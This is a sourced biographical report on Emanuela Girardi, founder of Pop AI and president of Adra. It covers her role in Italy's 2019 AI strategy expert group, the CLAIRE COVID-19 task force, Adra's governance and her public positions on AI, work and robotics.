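# Emanuela Girardi: career and roles in Italian and European AI policy

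## What did Emanuela Girardi do before AI policy, and why did she found Pop AI?

Emanuela Girardi is an Italian AI policy specialist who came to the field from business. She founded Pop AI (Popular Artificial Intelligence), a non-profit association that explains AI to the public. She sat on the expert group that Italy's Ministry of Economic Development appointed to draft proposals for a national AI strategy, and later became president of Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, which represents industry and research in a partnership with the European Commission. According to a conference profile, AIM Congress' *Emanuela Girardi*, she is on the industrial board of AIxIA, Italy's scientific society for AI, and the advisory board of CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI laboratories formerly called CLAIRE. She is also the founder and chief executive of the company AI Value, according to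 Adra's *Emanuela Girardi*.

### Education and business career

Girardi trained in business, taking her first degree at Bocconi University in Milan and then a CEMS master's at the Université catholique de Louvain in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium. CEMS, which stood for Community of European Management Schools, is an alliance of business schools in different countries that offer a joint master's in management.

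The two fullest accounts of these years are both titled *Emanuela Girardi*, one from AIxIA and the other from Women&Tech, an Italian non-profit that put her on a panel. They name her Bocconi degree differently ("Business Administration" in one, "Business Economics" in the other), but both names are probably translations of *economia aziendale*, a common Italian name for a business degree. Neither account gives a graduation year or mentions any training in computer science. The two texts match almost sentence for sentence, so they very likely come from a single original, and their agreement is weak corroboration.

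Her early jobs were in mobile telecommunications, broadband and video streaming. The broadband work involved "fibre to the home", in which the optical cable runs into the house instead of stopping at a street cabinet. Neither biography dates these jobs, but Women&Tech groups the sectors under the "new economy", a label people used for internet and telecoms businesses around the turn of the century. Both biographies say she lived, studied and worked in the United States and several European countries, but of those European countries they name only Belgium, and they give no employers or job titles for this period.

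She then moved to an Italian company in the car trade. AIxIA says she "became an entrepreneur" and managed the firm, while Women&Tech refers more loosely to "entrepreneurial experience". Neither makes clear whether she founded the company, owned part of it or ran it for someone else. Both call it a "commercial company", which suggests that it sold vehicles or parts rather than making them. Her work there included introducing new technologies and what both texts call the "digital transformation" of the business. Neither names the company, gives the years she spent there, or specifies which systems she introduced or what changed as a result.

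That digital work may have led her to AI, but neither biography mentions AI in connection with the car company, or gives the date she left or her reasons for turning to the new subject. Her personal reasons for founding Pop AI are therefore unknown, though she and her hosts have described the association's purpose.

### Pop AI

The only source for the 2018 founding date is SIDO's *Emanuela Girardi*, a speaker profile from a technology trade fair in Lyon that probably dates from 2024. Nothing contradicts the date, and a speaker page listing a 2020 event is consistent with it. That page, ITIF's *Emanuela Girardi*, comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, and introduces her as the founder of Pop AI and a member of the Italian government's expert group. It lists a webinar on how Europe's AI community could respond to COVID-19, which the foundation's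 Center for Data Innovation held on 31 March 2020.

AIxIA and Women&Tech describe Pop AI's purpose as explaining to people what AI technologies are and how they affect daily life. SIDO says it exists to make AI "accessible to all", which on its own could mean giving people tools to use. AIM Congress's wording, "accessible and understandable", fits the first two descriptions better, since Pop AI mainly aims to help people understand AI.

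EOSC Future's *Emanuela Girardi* describes Pop AI as an association that "investigates" AI's impact on daily life and raises awareness of its benefits and potential risks among companies as well as the public. The profile comes from the 2023 symposium of a project to build the European Open Science Cloud, a shared infrastructure for research data, where Girardi was due to talk about AI's possible impact on research. If the description is accurate, Pop AI does some research of its own, but the profile names no study or report that would confirm this. The other profiles mention only Pop AI's work explaining AI.

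Women&Tech's *Not just green* lists Girardi, under her Pop AI title, as a speaker at a talk on skills and models for a sustainable society. The programme covered new ways of studying, working and collaborating, and the knowledge and skills that these produce as "intelligent technologies" spread. Milan's councillor for mobility gave the official greetings, the other speakers included a manager from the software company SAP, and people could take part in person or by video stream. The listing gives no year, but Girardi's biography for the event describes her as a member of Adra's executive committee and not yet as its president, so it was written after Adra was created in May 2021. Because the event was Women&Tech's, her place on the panel is evidence of Pop AI's public presence more than of Pop AI's own programmes.

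The profiles contain almost nothing about the association's own activities. None of them lists a course, publication or campaign, or gives figures for members, staff, income or people reached. They describe its legal form only as a "non-profit association". In Italy an association is a body of members, whereas a foundation is built around an endowment, but the profiles don't identify Pop AI's members or funders. Its aims are clear enough, but we can't judge from these descriptions how much it has done towards them.

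### AI Value

Girardi is the founder and chief executive of AI Value, according to Adra and to *Emanuela Girardi*, IOT Solutions World Congress' page for a session she was due to give on 13 May 2025. Neither source includes a founding date, a client or a description of what the company sells. SIDO and AIM Congress don't mention the company, but speaker biographies are selective, so the omission proves little.

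Pop AI is a non-profit with a public mission that several organisations have described in similar terms. AI Value is a business, with no mission stated in any of these profiles. Its name might suggest that it advises firms on getting value from AI, but that would be a guess. EOSC Future counts companies among Pop AI's audiences, so the two organisations could deal with some of the same people, depending on what AI Value does.

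## What part did she play in Italy's AI strategy?

Girardi was one of 30 experts who wrote proposals for a national AI strategy in 2019 at the request of the Ministry of Economic Development. The group published jointly, and its papers do not link her to any particular chapter or recommendation. Other people wrote the programme that the government adopted in 2021, and a new committee wrote the strategy for 2024 to 2026.

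### How the ministry formed the group

The ministry, then under Luigi Di Maio, opened two calls for experts in September 2018, one for AI and one for blockchain, according to Pellicanò (2019), in *Ministry of Economic Development sets up two groups of experts*. Applications for the AI group closed at midnight on 15 October. The ministry's notice, *The Ministry sets up a Group of experts*, provides for up to 30 members in three blocs of ten. One was for companies working in AI; one for research centres, academics and think tanks; and one for the labour market, the professions, consumers, non-profits and civil society.

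MISE's *Proposte per una strategia italiana per l’intelligenza artificiale* (2019), which the group produced, lists Girardi as a member. The list doesn't give affiliations, so it doesn't show which bloc she belonged to. She was most likely in the civil society bloc, because Pop AI is a non-profit and her known business experience was in telecoms and cars, not in an AI company.

The ministry asked the group for policies to strengthen research, raise public and private investment, attract talent and develop the data economy. It also wanted a review of the law on safety and liability for AI products, and an assessment of AI's social and economic effects. Pellicanò gives the group's term as six months.

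Some profiles give this group a name easily confused with the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation lists Girardi as a member of the "High-Level Expert Group on AI of the Italian Government", and EOSC Future uses a similar title. The Commission announced the 52 members of its group in June 2018, three months before the Italian call opened, and Girardi is not on that group's membership list. The label probably started with the Ministero dello Sviluppo Economico's call for the blockchain group. *Avviso pubblico per la manifestazione d’interesse per la selezione di 30 componenti* was a call for "esperti di alto livello", or high-level experts.

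### From first meeting to consultation

The group first met on 21 January 2019 and held six meetings by May. Andrea Cioffi, a senator and junior minister, coordinated the work, and a ministry official, Mattia Corbetta, revised the content. Staff from the government's digital agency (AgID), staff from the government's Digital Transformation Team, and a commissioner from Consob, the stock market regulator, contributed.

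The text grew late in the drafting. The fifth draft, MISE's *Strategia italiana per l’intelligenza artificiale* (2019), is dated 10 May and has 83 pages and 36 numbered recommendations. The July version has 106 pages and 82 recommendations. It also mentions a subgroup on training and skills, alongside the four in the May draft (ethics and regulation, research and technology, the data economy, and public administration).

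The ministry had promised a public consultation and held one on a separate text, a draft national strategy based conceptually on the experts' proposals. According to beppegrillo.it, the blog of Beppe Grillo, who co-founded Di Maio's party, the Five Star Movement, the draft opened with a chapter on Italy's vision, followed by one for each of nine objectives. The European Commission's *Italy AI Strategy Report* links to the draft and the proposals as separate files.

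But people used the word "strategy" for both. In July 2020, scaleupitaly (2020), a news site on Italian start-ups, announced that the "AI National Strategy" was available, with a link to the experts' proposals. Another text, *Strategia Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2020), followed in September, with chapters on business, public administration, citizens, skills and data.

### What the experts proposed

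The experts wanted Italy to use AI for human welfare and sustainable development, an idea they called "RenAIssance". Their main industrial bet was on embedded AI, which runs inside or close to connected devices and machines instead of in a distant data centre. They thought this suited Italian industry. They also chose five broad areas for investment:

- connected devices, manufacturing and robotics
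- services, above all health but also finance
- transport, food and energy
- public services
- culture and the digital humanities

Spreading money across every sector would leave each investment too small to matter, as FIRSTonline's *Artificial Intelligence* summarised the argument.

On skills, the group proposed new school curricula, better-trained teachers and AI credits in both science and non-science degrees. It also proposed giving all workers, employed or not, a right to training and a portable record of what they had learned to show employers. For the general public, it suggested an Italian translation of the Finnish online course *Elements of AI*, a "digital academy" on the state broadcaster RAI and a touring AI festival.

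The largest research proposal was an Italian Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with about 600 people in central laboratories, plus ten university-linked centres of about 35 people each. A parallel organisation would transfer its results to industry. The group also wanted Europe to create a central AI research body modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and wanted Italy to bid to host all or part of it.

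The proposals for business included tax relief or subsidies for firms that hire people with doctorates in AI-related fields, and a permanent tax credit for research and development. New data intermediary companies would help small firms collect, label and sell their data, so they wouldn't have to sell it cheaply to a single large buyer.

In public administration, the experts wanted public data to belong to the state as a whole rather than to the office that collects it. They also suggested financial penalties for managers who failed to release open data in usable form.

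On ethics, they advised against separate Italian rules on transparency and recommended a European risk assessment, in which each company's duties depend on the risk it creates. Where nobody can quantify a risk, they favoured the precautionary principle. They also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a national fund to pay victims when there is no cover or when liability is hard to establish.

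The group proposed an interministerial steering body, the *cabina di regia*, to run the strategy. It would oversee the quality of regulation, monitor how digital technology affects productivity, and coordinate research, innovation and industrial policy. The group also wanted a review of the strategy every three years.

The experts sent the ministry an estimate of the total spending, but their final list of recommendations has few figures. The May draft has more:

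| Measure | Proposed spending | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI institute | About €80 million a year from year five | About 1,000 staff |
| Industrial doctorates | €80 million over three years | 1,000 doctorates |
| Industrial researchers | €90 million over three years | 500 posts |
| Professors | €150 million over five years | 100 posts |
| Technology challenges | €25 million over five years | Five projects a year |

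Private money would cover part of this, including 40% of the doctorates and 60% of the professorships. Some of the figures look rough. Funding for each professor comes to €300,000 per year, compared with €60,000 for a researcher, and the draft's only explanation for the gap is a mention of overheads.

### Is she a co-author of the strategy?

AIxIA writes that Girardi "has co-written the Italian AI strategy", and EOSC Future calls her its co-author. She is certainly a co-author of the 2019 proposals. The title page credits the whole group, and she is one of the 30 people listed at the end.

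That list is alphabetical, and the chapters have no individual bylines. The group named its subgroups by theme but didn't record who sat on them. It credited a diagram of the layers of digital technology to another member, Andrea Renda, and included several of his works in its bibliography, but there is nothing similar for Girardi. She may have written a good deal or very little.

The festival proposal is the best circumstantial sign of her influence, but it is a hint at most. The festival was meant to tell citizens what AI is, what it would bring to everyday life and what risks it carries, which is very close to Pop AI's purpose. But public information was an obvious topic for any such group, and other members came from consumer and civil society organisations.

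The word "strategy" is the weaker part of the claim. The experts wrote in their introduction that they had worked independently and that the text did not bind the government. But they had used the label themselves, with "Italian strategy" in the title of their May draft, so the profile writers didn't invent it. Women&Tech describes her more carefully as a member of the group that developed the strategy. It would be more exact to call her one of 30 experts who wrote the 2019 proposals.

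### Who wrote the later strategies?

In July 2021 the ministries for universities, economic development and technological innovation appointed a new working group of nine. *Intelligenza Artificiale, nasce il Gruppo di Lavoro sulla Strategia Nazionale* (2021) reported that the group would advise them on updating the strategy and fitting it to Italy's plan for spending European pandemic recovery money. The group's work led to the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021), published under the three ministries' names on 24 November.

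Girardi was not in the working group. Three of its members, Barbara Caputo, Rita Cucchiara and Michela Milano, had also been among the 30 experts of 2019, but the Governo Italiano programme called for a "radical" update of the national strategy. It set 11 priority sectors, whereas the 2019 group had wanted to concentrate on five broader ones.

The strategy for 2024 to 2026 came from another committee, coordinated by Gianluigi Greco. AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) records that the government created the committee by decree in October 2023 and presented it to the press that November. AgID (2024) announced the full text of the strategy on 22 July 2024 and said the committee had fourteen members. There is no evidence that Girardi was one of them.

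She is also absent from the committee now preparing the strategy for 2026 to 2028. The decree of 6 May 2026 from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), the prime minister's office, names 13 people, again with Greco as coordinator. Only Caputo and Paolo Benanti were also in the 2019 group. Andrea Orlandini, the president of AIxIA, is a member, and Girardi sits on AIxIA's industrial board. The committee can hear outside organisations, so she could contribute without a seat, but its proceedings are confidential. Its term ends by 31 January 2027 unless the government reactivates it.

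### What became of the recommendations?

Italy did get an AI institute. By February 2023, members of parliament were asking the government how a proposed AI agency would work with it (Ministero delle imprese e del made in Italy, *Istituzione di un’Agenzia per l’intelligenza artificiale*, 2023). *Artificial intelligence industry in Italy*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so a weak source, describes the institute, AI4I, as a bridge between research and industry that also supports training. Its name and industrial purpose fit the 2019 proposal well, but that doesn't show that the government was following the experts' advice or that it accepted the size and budget they had in mind.

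The experts' steering body has a partial counterpart in Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025. Under Article 19, which the 2026 decree quotes, the prime minister's office prepares the national strategy in agreement with the national AI authorities. It must consult the ministers for business, universities and defence on their areas. An interministerial committee for the digital transition approves the strategy at least every two years. Several ministries therefore have a formal part in the strategy, as the experts wanted, and the cycle is shorter than their three-year review. But the committee dates from a decree of March 2021, and Article 19 does not give it the oversight of regulation or the productivity work that the experts planned for their steering body.

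Money for pilot projects took much longer than the experts had hoped. The 2019 budget law had created a fund for AI, blockchain and connected devices, with €15 million a year for three years. The experts suggested using it for one or two technology challenges that could start in about a year. Companies could not apply to the fund until 21 September 2022, according to the Lecce chamber of commerce's notice *Blockchain e intelligenza artificiale* (2022). Of the €45 million available, €25 million was for AI.

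The group had also asked the government to monitor how automation affects workers' health, including stress. The labour ministry now has an observatory on AI at work, a subject on which Girardi has given evidence to parliament. Under a ministry decree, the observatory is to draw up a strategy for using AI at work, monitor the labour market and identify the sectors that AI affects most. These tasks overlap with the 2019 recommendation but do not explicitly include workers' health.

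## How did she come to lead Adra, and which posts does she hold now?

Girardi was a director of Adra by March 2023 and its president by mid-November of that year, a post she still held in September 2026. She probably joined through CLAIRE, one of Adra's five founders. She had helped to lead CLAIRE's volunteer research effort during the COVID-19 pandemic and later sat on its advisory board.

### AIxIA and CLAIRE

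The profiles differ on Girardi's seat at AIxIA, the Italian scientific society. Women&Tech puts her on the board of directors and AIM Congress on the "industrial board", while Adra's profile mentions only a board position. These may be two posts she held at different times, or two names for the same post. AIxIA's own profile of her lists her posts at CLAIRE and Adra but none at AIxIA. No profile gives a start date. Her earliest dated link to the society is from December 2020, when *The CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2020) listed it as one of her affiliations.

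CLAIRE launched in 2018 to strengthen AI research in Europe, especially "human-centred" AI. By January 2021, its network had more than 380 research groups and institutions in 35 countries, according to Tahovská (2021) in *CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative Video Series*.

Most profiles list Girardi as a member of CLAIRE's advisory board, which is separate from its board of directors. She probably joined after 2020. The December 2020 article lists CLAIRE posts for four of the other five people who coordinated the COVID-19 work, but none for her. A Women&Tech biography written after May 2021 lists her on the advisory board.

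### The COVID-19 initiative

CLAIRE launched its COVID-19 initiative on 20 March 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic in Europe. Girardi was one of six coordinators, and a CLAIRE team list names her as co-leader with Gianluca Bontempi, a computer scientist at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. She and 13 co-authors described the work in *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, *Ethics and Information Technology*, February 2021), which gives her affiliation as Pop AI, Turin.

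By the end of March the task force had signed up 150 volunteers. They could choose from 11 research topics, seven of which drew enough people and a leader. The groups ranged from five members, on robotics, to nearly 50, on medical images. The task force gathered information on other projects and tried to connect the researchers with health institutions and governments. It also had volunteers compile a catalogue of 129 resources, including 30 datasets and 21 open funding calls, so that everyone knew what was already under way elsewhere.

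Academic researchers led all seven groups, so Girardi's part was probably organisational. The paper doesn't divide the credit among the coordinators.

The clearest result was a public dataset for drug repurposing, the search for existing medicines that might work against a new disease. The bioinformatics group combined data on proteins, genes, drugs and the virus's interactions with its human hosts into a single network. Other work was less advanced:

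- The imaging group was writing a review of AI diagnosis from chest scans. It also planned to compare the publicly available diagnostic models on a common baseline, using Italy's national supercomputing centre.
- The scheduling group was working with the Galliera hospital in Genoa on staff rotas and the use of operating rooms.
- The robotics group kept a catalogue of the robots that laboratories could offer and the needs they might meet.

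The COVID-19 Infodemic Observatory, which tracked misinformation on social media, is hard to credit to the initiative. The December 2020 article lists it among the initiative's outcomes, but in the 2021 paper Bontempi and colleagues attribute it to the group leader's own laboratory at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute.

The volunteers had trouble getting help from doctors and public authorities, who were already busy with the pandemic. They often had to define the medical problems themselves, and the quickest teams had topics close to what they already knew. Data was the other obstacle, because institutions had collected it in different ways and few had systems for sharing it.

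Among its seven recommendations, the paper advises governments to include volunteer experts in their crisis planning and advises research teams to settle questions of ethics and data standards at the start. It also calls for a European data space that would give scientists access to medical data while protecting patients' anonymity. The paper also makes a case for a large central AI hub in Europe, similar to the CERN-like body that Girardi and the other ministry experts had proposed in 2019.

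AIhub's *CLAIRE COVID-19 taskforce webinar* (2020) reported in December that Girardi had used the webinar to call for better European coordination so that researchers could share good practice in AI and health. A month later she told an interviewer that the task force was considering a second phase, which would use AI to analyse and improve Europe's vaccination plan and would also set up a European initiative on AI in health. It is unclear whether either plan went ahead.

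### How Adra and its partnership work

Five organisations founded Adra on 21 May 2021, according to Adra's *About Us*:

- BDVA, the Big Data Value Association
- CLAIRE
- ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems
- EurAI, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence
- euRobotics, which represents the robotics community

Under the EU's previous research programme, Horizon 2020, big data and robotics had separate partnerships with the Commission. The new AI, Data and Robotics Partnership combines both fields with AI, and Adra's founders created the association as the partnership's private side. The partnership formally began on 23 June 2021, when Adra signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commission.

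Each side is to contribute up to €1.3 billion, according to slides that Girardi (2023) submitted to Italy's Chamber of Deputies. The Commission's share comes from Horizon Europe. The slides describe the other share as private investment "through Adra", but most of it cannot be the association's own money. Adra has more than 180 member organisations, according to its home page, and its *Articles of Association* (2024), an unofficial English version of a June 2022 text, cap the yearly fee at €50,000. If 180 members all paid the maximum, Adra would collect €9 million a year, or €90 million over the partnership's ten years. The rest would have to come from what companies and other participants invest in their own work. The slides don't include actual spending.

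Only organisations can join Adra. Companies join as industry members, and universities and research institutes join as research members. Non-profits with their own members can join as strategic members, the group to which all five founders belong. These three groups can vote. Trade unions, non-governmental organisations and public bodies can join as associate members, who may attend the General Assembly but not vote. Organisations in the United Kingdom and other countries that take part in Horizon Europe can also join.

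Adra influences policy mainly through its Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda, now in its fourth edition, which sets out what European research on AI, data and robotics should aim for. Members' experts work on the agenda in topic groups, and Adra's *Internal Regulations* (2025) require these groups to endorse it before the board approves it. Adra then puts its recommendations to the Commission, which draws up the Horizon Europe work programmes listing the subjects on which researchers and companies can apply for funding.

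Adra can recommend a topic, but it cannot put it into a work programme, award a grant or make law. It decides its own membership, budget and public positions, and it has issued policy papers and an open letter to European institutions.

This arrangement creates an obvious conflict of interest, because members can apply for the funding that their agenda helps to direct. Adra commits in its articles to seeking no direct or indirect financial benefit for its members, yet on its home page it lists new funding opportunities among the things the network creates. The Commission controls the work programmes, which limits the conflict but doesn't remove it.

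### The board and the president

The General Assembly is Adra's highest body, and each voting member has one vote. It elects the directors, chooses the president, and approves the budget and overall strategy. An ordinary resolution needs separate majorities among the industry and research members, so either group can block it.

Each candidate for Adra's board stands for AI, data or robotics, and comes from either an industry or a research member. The number of directors must be a multiple of six, with one director for each combination in every group of six, according to Adra's form for candidates (2025). Industry and research members vote only for candidates from their own group, while strategic members must choose one of the two ballots. Directors normally serve three years, with a third of the seats up for election each year.

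The president comes from outside the board. Under the articles, the directors propose a candidate, whom the General Assembly elects for a renewable three-year term. If the assembly rejects the candidate, the board must propose another. The candidate should be well regarded across Europe in Adra's three fields, have worked extensively in industry, and hold or have held a senior post in a European organisation. Girardi's years in telecoms and the car trade, and her post at AI Value, would help her meet the industry criterion.

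Once elected, the president chairs the board and the assembly, sets the assembly's agenda after consulting the board, and represents Adra to political institutions. The president also gives general guidelines to the secretary-general, who runs the office. Either the president or two vice-presidents must approve some larger unbudgeted commitments.

The president has little power to decide policy alone, since the president isn't a director and can't break a tied board vote. The six vice-presidents, one for each combination of field and member type, must meet every two weeks under the 2025 regulations. In urgent cases they can act together without asking the board first, but the board must ratify their actions. If a sixth of the directors raise a "formal concern" about a motion, the vote stops while the vice-presidents decide whether to return it to the board, unchanged or revised.

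A director who wants to sign a policy paper in Adra's name needs the approval of a majority of the board. The regulations don't specify whether this also applies to the president. The file name of this 2025 version marks it as a proposal, so some details may differ from the rules in force.

Girardi can put arguments to ministers and commissioners on behalf of a large network, and as chair she can shape what the board discusses. But she needs the agreement of Adra's directors and members to commit it to a strategy.

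### From director to president

Adra's members had elected a new board by 14 March 2023, when Insight SFI Research Centre's *Prof Ed Curry elected to board of AI, Data, Robotics Association (ADRA)* (2023) announced Curry's election. PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association* lists 18 directors, nine for industry and nine for research. Girardi is among the industry directors, as chief executive of "AI Value CA Group". Marina Bill, a group vice president of the engineering company ABB, was president.

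Adra's membership rules may explain why Girardi stood as the head of AI Value, a company, and not of Pop AI, a non-governmental organisation. Only voting members can propose a director. Companies can be voting members, but non-governmental organisations normally join without a vote.

She may have had a role in Adra before that election. Women&Tech calls her a member of Adra's "executive committee", a body that isn't in the articles. The phrase could loosely refer to either the board elected in 2023 or the founding board that the five associations appointed earlier.

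Girardi then succeeded Bill within about eight months. EOSC Future's speaker page for its 2023 symposium already lists her as president, but the page is undated. The earliest firm date for her as president is 15 November 2023, on the title page of her slides for the Chamber of Deputies. The exact date of her election and the reason for the change are unknown. She would have had to give up her seat as a director, since under the articles a president can't hold one. AIxIA's profile, which still describes her as a director, is therefore out of date.

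Adra held its next known board election at the General Assembly of 30 June 2025. Candidates had until 23 June to apply, and voting opened on 25 June. Martel Innovate announced on 4 July that its chief executive, Monique Calisti, had won a seat (*Dr Monique Calisti elected to ADRA Board of Directors*, 2025). She had served on the board in 2021 and 2022, according to Digital for Planet, a non-profit she founded. There is no public list of the other winners. The vote was for directors, so Girardi's office did not depend on it.

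She was still president later that year, when she signed an agreement between Adra and SPRINT Robotics at a robotics conference in Amsterdam. SPRINT Robotics is a network for companies that use robots in inspection and maintenance. The two organisations agreed to involve such companies more closely in shaping new technology, look for funding, and align their plans with European programmes. SPRINT Robotics (2025) reported the signing on 21 December.

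Adra's *Board of Directors Nomination* called another board election for 20 May 2026, but its result is not public either. Girardi's three-year term should have come up for renewal at about this time, since she was elected in 2023. The latest evidence is from 27 September 2026, when Radio Radicale's *Puntini sull'AI* (2026), an Italian radio programme on AI, introduced her as president. By then she had won a second term, was finishing her first, or was staying on until a successor took over, as Adra's articles require.

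### Her other posts

In Italy, Girardi also sits on the board of Fondazione per la Scuola, an education foundation linked to Compagnia di San Paolo, a philanthropic foundation in Turin. She is also on the board of IGF Italy, the national branch of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. AIM Congress lists her as vice president of IGF Italy and as a co-founder and board member of EquALL, a gender equality initiative.

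She teaches AI and sustainable development on HumanAIze, a master's programme at the Politecnico di Torino, Turin's technical university. The profiles don't list an academic title or her teaching hours.

In 2021 she received an Inspiring Fifty award for women in technology in Italy. Adra's profile describes the winners as among the "most inspiring" women in the field, whereas AIM Congress calls them the 50 "most influential".

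Most of these posts have no published start or end date. In the table, "current" means that a dated source from 2026 confirms the post. "Unconfirmed" means that the latest evidence is older or undated, though she may well still hold the post. Many entries rely on the biography that IOT Solutions World Congress published for its May 2025 event.

| Post | Dates known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| President, Adra | By 15 November 2023 to at least 27 September 2026 | Current |
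| Director for industry, Adra | By March 2023, until she became president | Past |
| Founder and president, Pop AI | Founded 2018; listed as president in May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Founder and chief executive, AI Value | By early 2023; listed in May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Board or industrial board, AIxIA | Affiliated by December 2020; board position listed in May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Advisory board, CLAIRE (now CAIRNE) | Probably after 2020; board position listed in May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
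| Co-leader, CLAIRE COVID-19 task force | 2020 to at least January 2021 | Past; end date unknown |
| Member, ministry expert group | 2019 | Past |
| Board member and vice president, IGF Italy | Board position listed in May 2025; vice presidency undated | Unconfirmed |
| Board member, Fondazione per la Scuola | Listed in May 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Teacher, Politecnico di Torino | Undated | Unconfirmed |
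| Co-founder and board member, EquALL | Undated | Unconfirmed |
| Inspiring Fifty Italy | 2021 | Award |

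## What has she argued for in public?

Girardi has argued that Europe needs its own AI, that companies and public offices need help to use it, and that governments should invest heavily in both. Her fullest statement on record is a set of slides for parliament in 2023. The only records of her later talks on physical AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world, are a conference abstract and a radio programme's summary.

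Adra has published much more than this during her presidency. Its papers are collective work, so they are better evidence of the association's position than of hers.

### Her evidence to parliament

In September 2023 the labour committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies opened an inquiry into AI and work, especially generative AI. It heard Adra on 15 November, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2025). In her slides for the hearing, Girardi compared AI to steam power and electricity as a technology that can change a whole economy, and predicted that everyone would have a personal chatbot within five years.

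Her figures on jobs measure different things:

- Generative AI could affect more than 40% of occupations within three years.
- AI could add 7% to global GDP, or about $7 trillion, and expose the equivalent of over 300 million full-time jobs to automation.
- AI built into existing software and machinery could do between 47% and 56% of work tasks.
- About 9% of jobs risk disappearing entirely, while another 35% face deep change.

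Only the 9% figure refers to jobs disappearing. A job is "exposed" if AI could do some of its tasks, and the person doing it may well keep it. The committee's final report cites 2023 studies by the OECD and the International Labour Organization, which found generative AI more likely to augment jobs than to destroy them. Her split between 9% and 35% is consistent with that finding. The three years in her first figure ended in November 2026, but "affect" is too vague to check the forecast against.

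She was more pointed about office work. She cited a Harvard Business School working paper in which consultants with access to GPT-4 worked 25% faster, completed 12% more tasks and produced work rated 40% higher in quality, with the least skilled gaining the most. She also cited a study of online freelance platforms, which found that copywriters and graphic designers had lost work and that their earnings had fallen even more sharply. She also used an OpenAI estimate that people on six-figure salaries are about three times as exposed to AI as those on $30,000.

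She concluded that better qualifications do not protect people from losing work and income. This goes slightly beyond her evidence. The salary estimate concerns exposure, and the freelance study covers short-term effects in a market where clients can drop a supplier without notice, so salaried professionals may fare differently.

Her main remedy was training. Under what she called an "industry 6.0" plan, companies would have to train their employees in AI to qualify for public funds. She wanted the government to bring AI experts into public administration, work out how many specialists the country needs, and then attract students to the relevant technical courses, degrees and doctorates. She also wanted the state to teach everyone else what AI is and isn't, how it works and how to manage its risks, and to train teachers. This is close to Pop AI's purpose.

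She also warned that people without digital skills would be "the new poor", since they need those skills to take part in public life. She was more hopeful about workplace safety. Italy had 1,090 deaths at work in 2022 and 657 in the first eight months of 2023. She proposed using sensors and machine data to predict faults, stop equipment before it fails and warn workers of danger, but she didn't estimate how many deaths this would prevent.

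Italian and European companies mostly used American generative AI models, and Girardi saw no valid European alternative. Because such models can invent facts and reproduce bias, she wanted Europe to train its own on "European values", through large public-private collaborations like the one around the German company Aleph Alpha. Training in Europe would give Europeans more control over a model's data and behaviour, but wouldn't by itself stop the model from inventing facts.

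She criticized Italian governments most harshly. She wrote that they had produced three AI strategies but had no plan for carrying them out, no dedicated budget, no AI ministry and no government AI team. She estimated that billions of euros were needed. She also wrote that Italy had no AI institute, though she may have meant that the planned one wasn't yet working.

### Physical AI and the Robotics Catalyst

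By 2025 her focus had moved from office software to machines. She was due to give a half-hour keynote, *Physical AI and Europe's Future in the Global AI Race*, at the IOT Solutions World Congress in Barcelona on 13 May 2025. According to the abstract, AI is moving out of the cloud and into equipment that must react in real time, where Europe's strength in robotics and automation could become an advantage. The Italian experts had also backed embedded AI in 2019. The abstract also describes a €200 billion European Commission investment initiative as a welcome step, and lists gaps in standards, security risks and AI's energy demand as obstacles.

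She returned to the subject on Radio Radicale on 27 September 2026. According to the programme's summary of the interview, which may be in the presenter's words, physical AI already works in logistics, farming, inspection and manufacturing, but an effective demonstration is still a long way from a product that is reliable, safe and ready for wide use. A robot can impress an audience by picking up one part, but on a production line it has to do so thousands of times, with parts lying at odd angles and people walking past.

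Good research alone won't close that gap. The summary also mentions common standards, shared industrial data and supply chains that depend less on single suppliers. It describes technological sovereignty as being able to keep operating, negotiate and choose. On that definition, a manufacturer is sovereign if it can keep operating after losing a foreign supplier and can bargain because it has other suppliers to turn to. It doesn't need a European version of every component. This goal is more modest than the partnership's aim on her 2023 slides, which was to secure European sovereignty over AI, data and robotics technologies and know-how.

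The interview also covered the Robotics Catalyst, Adra's main proposal for getting robots from the laboratory into factories. Adra would coordinate it with SPRINT Robotics, according to Adra's *From pilots to productivity*. Adra's *Catalyst* (February 2026) proposes that a board of senior industry executives choose the problems and contribute money, data and commitments to buy. An independent programme manager would then fund competing projects in stages, from proof of concept through simulation to a pilot line, and end those that fall behind.

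The most concrete part of the plan is a network of Robot Skills Qualification Centres. A "robot skill" is a reusable ability, such as picking parts out of a bin or placing them precisely. The centres would test each skill under realistic conditions and publish comparable results on reliability, safety and compatibility with other equipment. That would help with the "sim-to-real gap", where a robot succeeds in simulation but fails on a real factory floor. Small firms would benefit most, because they can't afford long trials of their own.

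The plan has official backing. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* page describes the Catalyst as a flagship that builds on Adra, and Adra says the strategy names Adra as the primary implementing partner. But the February paper has no budget, and Adra still calls the Catalyst "proposed". In July 2026 the Commission announced a European Parliament event to discuss a coordinated initiative for AI-powered robotics, so the political questions were probably still unsettled.

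Adra has an interest in the programme because it would help run it, and its members could join as suppliers, researchers or customers. The centres' value depends on buyers trusting their results. Adra promises independence in its two descriptions of the centres but doesn't explain who would own or oversee them.

### Adra's robotics strategy

Adra's *AI-powered robotics* (2025) is the longer statement behind the Catalyst. Its cover is dated May, and Adra published it on 16 July 2025. Gregorio Ameyugo of CEA, a French public research organisation, led the editorial team. The paper doesn't name Girardi as an author or in its acknowledgements.

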